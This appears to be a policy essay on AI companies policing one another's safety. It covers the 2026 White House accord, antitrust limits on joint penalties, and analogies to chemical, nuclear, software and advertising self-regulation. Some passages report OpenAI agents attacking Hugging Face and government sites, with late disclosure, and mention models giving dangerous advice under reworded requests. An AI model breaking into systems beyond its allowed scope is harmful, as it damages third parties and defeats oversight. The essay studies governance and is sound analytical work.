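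Others doubted that the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American and Chinese reactions were also discouraging for the third step. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

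The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September Amodei wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators worked on laws, because laws take time. By the end of November, embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Amodei evidently didn't expect Anthropic's example to be enough, because he was asking for legislation to require such evaluators everywhere, along with safety testing and limits on the speed of development.

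### The White House accord

The Trump administration took up part of Amodei's plan in voluntary form. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

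The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

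Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the four promises requires a signatory to criticise another, report it or stop doing business with it. The auditors report to the audited company's board, and the promises don't include publishing the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no standard testing method. A careless company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and an easy test, and its competitors might never find out.

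The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable. An outside auditor working within a company can learn things that rivals can't, so the accord may still prevent some accidents if the auditors are good.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and set the accord's first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement that each company had agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December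 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have held the board committee's first meeting.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force "set" the December deadline, whereas the White House says the companies agreed to it. Either way, the announcement includes no penalty for missing it. Still, if a company has to name its auditor publicly, anyone can see whether it has done so by New Year's Eve. Public criticism seems to have worked best on demands like this one, which are easy to meet and check. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good.

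### Who can punish a breach?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory skips its audit, the other five can criticise it but have no agreed way to penalise it. The administration could use its influence informally, for example when it awards contracts, but an administration that wants companies to press ahead may not want to.

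Embedded evaluators have more information but little power. They can report a broken promise, and METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack show that such a report can embarrass a company. But they can't fine the company or stop a release, and they depend on it for access. An evaluator who is too critical might not get the next contract unless a law or a shared fund protects the arrangement.

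A company might face more serious consequences for lying about what it has done. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an audit it never commissioned would risk legal action. Investors could also sue a listed company that misled them. These laws would not help against a company that openly withdrew from the accord, because it would no longer be claiming to comply.

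### The competition-law obstacle

The companies could agree to punish any company that broke the accord. This might be illegal in the United States, even if they sincerely wanted to make AI safer.

In the 1930s, the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, tried to stop other firms from copying its members' designs. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The Guild sent people to inspect the shops, held hearings to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who broke its rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the boycott. The Guild argued that copying was wrong and that the boycott was a reasonable response, but the Court held that this did not justify private firms setting up their own system of laws, trials and punishments.

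Effective norm enforcement among AI companies would look uncomfortably like the Guild's system. The companies would need three things the Guild had: inspectors to find out who was careless, some fair way to hear the accused, and a penalty that hurt.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds, arguing that pressure to offer the lowest price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition made engineering less safe. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception. The Court left room for ethical rules that regulate competition without suppressing it.

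Subscribers to the main chatbots are making a very similar argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI under another name), filed on 18 September 2026, though SBS gives the date as 20 September. They argue that antitrust law doesn't let rival companies agree that competing has become too dangerous, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but claim that a joint slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite "Pacing the Frontier" as an early sign of coordination, although it asked for government action. Their lead lawyer also fears that AI could kill everyone, and he thinks this is more likely if the companies control safety through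 private agreements.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Musk's three words in support of an essay are weak evidence of one. But the lawsuit may make executives more careful about voicing support for each other, and perhaps about criticizing a company that refuses to join them.

The law has become somewhat more flexible since 1941. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member wasn't automatically illegal. Legality depended mainly on whether the cooperative had market power or controlled something firms needed to compete. An AI industry body could therefore probably expel a member over safety if the member could compete without belonging to it. Expulsion would be much riskier if the body controlled access to chips or compulsory insurance. The table roughly compares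 the methods.

| Method | What a careless company could lose | Legal risk when competitors use it together |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Reputation | Low, if each company still decides for itself whom to deal with |
| Published comparison | Reputation and some customers | Fairly low, unless the tests are rigged against a competitor |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The benefits of membership | Moderate, or high if members control something essential |
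| Joint refusal to supply or partner | Revenue, and perhaps its business | High |
| Compulsory mutual insurer | Cover, and so the right to operate | Depends on the law that creates it |

The penalties most likely to change a careless company's behaviour are mostly ones that competitors may not safely agree on. A company acting alone can usually refuse to deal with another, but then it faces the free-rider problem again.

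Courts have good reasons to be suspicious of safety standards set by competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit (the pipe that protects electrical wiring) packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote against approving plastic conduit. The steel makers raised safety concerns about plastic, but they also sold its main competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from antitrust liability. The leading AI companies could similarly write a safety standard that excludes cheaper competitors.

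### Proposed remedies

Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The two requests are very different, because companies can discuss how to test for a danger without reducing competition, while a joint slowdown is meant to reduce it.

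FTC chair Ferguson was hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his view that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Even OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

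Several current and former officials think existing law allows enough cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. A developer can also describe a plan to the department through its business review process, and officials will state whether they currently intend to challenge it. Their answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

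Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance for AI could cover test methods, dangerous model behaviour and ways to fix it. It would do little for an agreement on when to release a model or how fast to develop one, because the 2014 statement deliberately left out information on matters such as output and strategy.

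Congress could go further and protect particular kinds of agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a slowdown pact can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover it. That law mainly ensures that courts weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and it reduces the damages that participants may owe if they have notified the government.

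Most of these remedies concern how companies may cooperate with one another. None of the officials has offered to let companies jointly punish one that won't cooperate, and the accord's regular meetings don't authorize it. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings themselves may raise antitrust concerns. If legislators wanted companies to enforce safety norms against each other, they could let an independent body investigate and impose penalties, with a right of appeal to the courts. That would reduce the risk of companies using safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor, but the companies would no longer be enforcing the norms themselves.

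## Have other industries disciplined their own careless members?

Companies in the chemical, nuclear, software and advertising industries have criticised or punished careless peers. Some do it in private and some in public, and the results have been very uneven.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The next year, Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes for members of their trade association. The American association adopted the codes in 1989 because the public had a low opinion of the industry, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Nash argues that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy.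 Companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining it, so a strict code gives them a reason to stay out.

Executives of leading chemical firms privately put pressure on non-compliant ones at industry meetings, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at several dangerous industries after the 2010 spill. The industry's American association can also expel a member that ignores its codes, but an expelled company could still make chemicals. The commission cites research suggesting that peer pressure did more than the threat of expulsion.

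The pollution data give less reason to trust this pressure. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other American chemical companies, using government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants and 1,500 companies. After allowing for size and type of business, King and Lenox found that members polluted more than non-members to begin with and improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will take advantage of it.

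Members may have had problems that were harder to fix. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in a 2013 study, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In several analyses in an earlier version, they put the increase in air pollution at 7% to 9%. The estimate seems to depend on the method, but they did not find in either version that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

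The same economists found a better result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of nearly 70%. Members may have taken more care over accidents because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while few people notice if a plant's emissions fall a little more slowly than its neighbour's.

The industry said in 2002 that King and Lenox's criticism was out of date. It had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The American association later required independent auditors to certify members' management systems. The data in these studies end in 2001 at the latest, so they can't show whether the auditors made a difference. A company can have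 impressive procedures and still pollute, so certification alone wouldn't show that members were polluting less.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. That December, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had realised that the public would blame all of them for the next accident, whichever company caused it. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

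The Deepwater Horizon commission describes how the inspections worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility they were inspecting. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. The institute's 2010 budget was $99 million, or almost $1 million per reactor. It matched industry salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

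Once a year, the institute's president met privately with the chief executives and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting, and others might offer to lend him staff. At dinner that evening, the institute publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4.

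Bad grades also cost money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades and charges well-run plants less. The insurer also requires its customers to belong to the institute or arrange equally good oversight elsewhere. As of 2011, no utility had ever left the institute. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can shut them down. The institute tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants but keeps its grades from the public.

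### What happened at Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this system came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The fullest record of the test is a confidential letter that the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a member of the company's board in January 1988. The letter survives because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

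Pate's inspectors warned the company's top executives about declining performance after a visit in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team to check on progress. The inspectors raised the grade to a 4 after their visit in October 1986.

Less than six months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. An NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once all dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. People interviewed in the company's own investigation also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

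The Deepwater Horizon commission writes that the institute's concerns prompted the shutdown. In his letter, Pate credits six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. They complained to its management without result, then told the NRC. The institute had identified the bad management two years earlier, but it took whistleblowers and a regulator to stop the reactors.

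The NRC also found sloppy work and complacency in its own review of the plant in June 1986, and its chairman later met the chief executive privately. But neither the NRC nor the institute acted decisively until insiders described what the operators were doing. The commission says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after receiving one.

The institute had more effect after the shutdown. In his letter, Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that the company had punished its operators but held nobody at headquarters accountable. He wanted the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, insisting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Three Mile Island Alert, a group that monitors the industry, records that he resigned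 five days later. By April the company had a new chief executive, who accepted that the shutdown had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

Trout, citing Rees's book, says that the institute orchestrated the removal of the two top executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. Pate's letter suggests that the institute acted more openly, since he asked the company itself to pass on the information. In either version, the institute's criticism was powerful because it reached people who could hurt the company. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and fined 33 current and former workers between $500 and $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The shutdown cost the company far more, with reported losses of $58 million by January 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert.

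The institute kept its grades secret, so people living near Peach Bottom could not have known when it first gave the plant a 5. Secrecy has some advantages, because operators may speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, and chief executives can admit problems to one another without frightening investors. But it also let the company run the plant for more than a year with one of the two lowest grades while its neighbours were unaware.

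A shared reputation can encourage companies to hide each other's mistakes. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer after the accident. As damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did.

American nuclear plants have become safer and have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the institute began its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that the collective rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. But every American nuclear utility joined the institute, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both the institute and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and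 has asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them. I think the institute probably deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much.

### A deadline for fixing a rival's software

The institute kept its criticism private for as long as it could, but Google's Project Zero does so only for a fixed period. Google set up this team in 2014 to look for serious security flaws in widely used software, including Apple's and Microsoft's. When the team finds a flaw, it tells the company privately and allows 90 days for a fix. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details, which helps users protect themselves but may also help attackers.

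The team has adjusted the rule several times. A company gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021, when a company fixes a flaw on time, the team has normally waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing each flaw within a week of reporting it, naming the company and the product but giving no technical details.

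Microsoft objected strongly in January 2015, when Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Chris Betz of Microsoft wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might suffer for it. He had a point, since waiting two more days would have done users little harm. But if Google waived its deadline whenever a competitor complained, the deadline would soon stop being binding. The next month, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that had already scheduled a fix, as Microsoft had.

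From 2019 to 2021, Project Zero reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule, and companies fixed 93% of them. The average repair took about 80 days in 2018, 67 in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Only one flaw in 2021 remained unfixed after the deadline and any grace period. Over the three years, Microsoft took 83 days on average, Apple 69 and Google 44.

These figures don't prove that the deadline made companies faster, because we have no comparison with similar flaws that the team reported without one. Companies were also getting better at releasing updates in general. But Microsoft's complaint is some evidence that companies dislike missing the deadline and so have a reason to hurry.

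Google gains commercially when its competitors look insecure, so it also matters how Project Zero treats Google's own products. The team applies the same deadline to them, and in November 2022 it publicly criticised makers of Android phones, including Google, for failing to pass on fixes for a flawed graphics component. This makes its criticism of Apple or Microsoft more believable, though readers still have to trust Google not to interfere with the team.

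### Complaints between advertisers

The National Advertising Division, part of the American nonprofit BBB National Programs, has handled businesses' complaints about one another's advertising since 1971. A company that thinks a competitor's claim is misleading pays a fee and files a challenge. The division asks the advertiser for evidence, considers both sides' arguments and publishes a decision, which the advertiser may appeal. It can recommend that a company change or drop a claim, but it can't fine anyone.

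If an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow the decision, the division normally refers the case to the FTC and announces the referral. The FTC doesn't have to act, but most companies would rather change an advertisement than explain it to a federal agency.

The division usually handles between 100 and 200 cases a year and reports that well over 90% of advertisers comply. But companies can comply by promising to change an advertisement that had nearly finished running anyway, and the figure leaves out misleading claims that nobody challenged. Still, the caseload shows that competitors will pay to criticise one another when the procedure is clear and much cheaper than a lawsuit.

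The rules also limit what a critic can gain. A company can get a rival to withdraw a false claim, but both companies have to keep the case confidential until the division decides it, and neither may use the result to promote itself.

The division already reviews advertising for AI products. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop advertising that said its Apple Intelligence features were "available now", because some of them weren't. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations. The division raised that case itself, but an AI company could bring a similar one if a rival advertised its model as the safest on the market without good evidence. The division can't do much, however, about a company that runs no safety tests and makes no claims about safety.

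### Which conditions hold in AI?

The table compares the four schemes on conditions that might explain their results.

| Scheme | Who can check compliance? | Does one failure damage the others? | What can an offender lose? | Is a state behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Mostly the company itself, until auditors came in | Yes, as Bhopal showed | Membership and the good opinion of other executives | Ordinary pollution law, which is separate from the codes |
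| Nuclear institute | Trained inspectors with access to the plant | Yes, severely | Cheap insurance, and sometimes executives' jobs | Yes, a regulator that can close the plant |
| Project Zero | Any competent researcher | Only a little | Reputation, and users' safety | No |
| National Advertising Division | Reviewers who see the advertiser's evidence | A little, if people stop believing advertisements | The claim, and some reputation | Yes, the FTC |

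After Bhopal, every chemical company had a reason to restore the industry's reputation, but that was evidently not enough, because members of Responsible Care could benefit from the programme's good name while others did the work. Some schemes don't need a government behind them. Project Zero can act alone because its researchers can prove that a flaw exists, and publishing the flaw causes trouble for the company without any further penalty.

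AI developers meet the first condition only for some demands. A rival's researcher can check whether a company has published a system card, and she can often show that a model gives dangerous advice. She could give the company 90 days to fix the problem, as Project Zero would. But a developer can't always fix a model as it would a program. It may train the model to refuse one wording of a request and find that another still works. If the advice concerns biological weapons, publishing the method of getting it after 90 days could also be far more dangerous than publishing most software flaws. The researcher might publish only that the model failed, and give the details to a regulator or another evaluator.

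The second condition probably holds. Trout expects a disaster at one AI developer to damage the reputation of them all, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. He adds that good intentions wouldn't remove the danger, because a developer might wrongly believe that its model was safe. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would release a dangerous model would be about 40%. The developers could reduce that risk by checking one another's judgement before a release.

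However, nuclear operators could share information more easily than AI developers can. In the 1980s, American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an inspector from another utility did not usually work for a competitor. They also used a few known reactor designs. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought a similar institute for oil drilling would be harder to create, because drillers might fear exposing their technology to competitors and would want assurances about antitrust law. AI developers have both problems, and they guard their training methods closely.

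The commission also warned against letting a lobbying group run such a body. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for the oil industry while lobbying against stricter regulation, and industry officials told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission therefore wanted a separate safety institute. AI companies that set standards under the White House accord could also be tempted to keep them weak if the people writing them lobby for the companies.

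AI developers have much less power to punish one another than nuclear operators do. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute. A developer can operate without joining the forum. It can also operate without insurance that depends on good behaviour, unless legislators create the compulsory mutual insurer that Trout proposes. American officials also have less power over a dangerous model than the NRC has over a reactor. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than the Peach Bottom fine and a tiny fraction of what the shutdown cost.

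The commission gives two examples of what can happen when officials leave safety to a voluntary scheme. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, after the banks had misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Regulators also stepped back from controlling coal ash after power companies adopted a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

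### When self-regulation is more than symbolic

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review past disasters and their lessons for AI. They argue that self-regulation creates only an appearance of safety unless companies protect people who raise concerns and face consequences for ignoring documented dangers. Otherwise, companies can adopt codes and publish documents without changing how they make decisions.

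Kroll and colleagues think a company may restrain itself when carelessness would hurt its own long-term business. Large internet companies, for example, often give their reliability engineers an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail. Once a product has used up its budget, the engineers can delay new features until it becomes more reliable. Managers can usually overrule them, but only by visibly taking responsibility. This works because the company agrees on the limit before anyone knows which product it will delay. Where safety conflicts with both short-term and long-term profit, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside.

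The cases here mostly support Kroll and colleagues, except on chemicals and finance. They list both among the industries transformed by recognising that their survival depended on safety, but the pollution data on Responsible Care and the failure of the banks' voluntary programme suggest that this overstates how much the two industries changed.

Kroll and colleagues also warn that official critics can become a formality. They cite experiments in which one member of a team had to play devil's advocate. The dissent had little effect when the others thought it was just part of the procedure. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. By that standard, the nuclear inspectors at Peach Bottom had enough information and independence but too little influence until the NRC had shut the plant.

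Finally, they argue that self-regulation depends on whether experts are free to speak and act inside their companies. AI developers compete fiercely for skilled staff, so a researcher who thinks her employer is careless can often move to a company that takes safety more seriously. That gives careless companies a reason to improve. But if the most worried researchers keep leaving, these companies will have fewer people who would notice and report the equivalent of a sleeping operator.

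## What can regulation do that norms cannot?

A careless company can carry on after its most worried researchers leave. A legislature could still require it to keep records of its safety tests, show them to inspectors and pay a penalty if it lied about them.

### The case for law

Norms restrain people who want something from those who disapprove of them. xAI seemed to need very little from the people who criticised Grok's images. Regulation can restrain a company in that position because the company has to pay a fine whatever it thinks of the regulator.

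Law can also protect careful companies from rivals who would undercut them. In the model by Askell and colleagues, a company compares the payoffs from taking care (*a* if its rival is careful, *b* if not) with those from cutting corners (*c* and *d*), and its choice can depend on *p*, its trust in the rival. Suppose a law adds an expected penalty *f* for carelessness, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Care is then the better choice if

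*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·(*c* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·(*d* − *f*).

This is true for every value of *p* as long as *f* is larger than both *c* − *a* and *d* − *b*, so the company no longer needs to trust its rival. But if cutting corners would earn a company an extra $40 million, and it expects the regulator to catch it half the time, the fine must exceed $80 million to deter it, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

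A regulator can also demand evidence that a company would rather keep to itself. Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah stress this in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), noting that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. More incidents then came to light, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and several US government websites. OpenAI said nothing about at least one of these for weeks, and outside investigators found it. Altman explained, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral. A company may also need time to find out what its agents did, but outsiders can't tell a slow investigation from a cover-up, and a legal deadline would at least limit how long either could last.

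Another argument for law is financial. Training the most capable models is so expensive that developers depend on investors and on suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. A company that gives up too much profit for safety may lose their support and fall behind, so the companies still at the frontier will tend to be those that put profit first. For example, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

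This argument is too strong if it means that no company will ever make a sacrifice. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, and Amodei says it will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Safety work can also be profitable, because customers want models that follow instructions. But investors have much less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers, which are the ones a law would most need to require.

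### Do voluntary promises give way?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That is fairly strong evidence that promises are unreliable, since Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. Its delay nine months later shows that a company can do more than it has promised, but nobody outside Anthropic could have required the delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

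Some companies have written the weakness into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), examines clauses that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds little danger if the first is already available. This is most plausible for risks like help with a biological weapon, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help.

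A clause that lets a company match a competitor's weaker safeguards works badly for accidents. Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each, and without safeguards each would give seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million. 100 people would get such advice if one company removed its safeguards, and 200 would if the other followed. GovAI also doubts that a company can judge a competitor's model and safeguards accurately enough to use such a clause safely. It warns that standards could drop suddenly across the industry after one company defects, or slip too gradually for anyone to notice.

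In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) assessed whether each provision of OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. They found many requests and no demands. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it. The board may reverse his decision, but nothing guarantees that it will. The policy prioritizes testing for three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), which Coggins and colleagues match to three of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks.

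The study is a little unfair to OpenAI. Its method almost guarantees that it will find no demands in a voluntary policy, since Coggins and colleagues treat any such document as "nothing more than a PDF file". They also say that Altman co-led the board's safety committee, but they rely on an announcement from May 2024, and he left the committee that September. OpenAI also tests for some of the other risks, such as bias, outside this policy.

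OpenAI can use the clause about competitors only if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous system, judges that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and remains more protective than the other developer. These limits are sensible, but if every company followed the same rule, each would only have to be slightly more protective than the least careful one.

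Outside pressure has improved some voluntary practices. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in late 2025 that four of the five American companies the institute graded were answering its survey, and he credited Google with becoming more open about its whistleblowing policy (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). But disclosing a policy is much easier than producing a convincing plan to control superintelligence, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

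### When companies certify themselves

A company can follow its own safety procedures and still become more careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. Without anyone needing to act in bad faith, NASA took each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

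Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are especially exposed to this because they define their own safety tests, run them and interpret the results. They compare this with the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee. When FAA engineers raised concerns, FAA managers overruled them.

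Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three disasters in their paper can't show how often self-certification ends badly, because they chose cases that did. In the Boeing case, the aircraft industry also had a powerful regulator and detailed rules, but the regulator had handed much of its job back to the manufacturer. They therefore don't think new rules will be enough by themselves. They want evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the developer, and an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

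### The case against relying on law

Laws are slow to pass, though Congress can sometimes move quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that one AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, went from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which proposals to pass, and that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

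If Trump vetoed a bill, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House from January. If every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them. Public pressure, when it works at all, can be much faster than legislation. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause less than three weeks after the press exposed it.

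State law is a partial answer. California can pass rules without the president's signature, and its governor has recommended much stronger ones than those now in force. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit how much computing power it devotes to AI that does AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan. Wiblin thinks the rules need to be in place within three to nine months to have much effect on self-improving AI. That would be extraordinarily fast, and companies could challenge the rules in court.

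Officials may also know too little to write good rules or to enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and finds that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. People also mostly learn to evaluate the newest models by building them, so expertise accumulates inside the companies. A regulator without that expertise may end up trusting the company, as the FAA did with Boeing.

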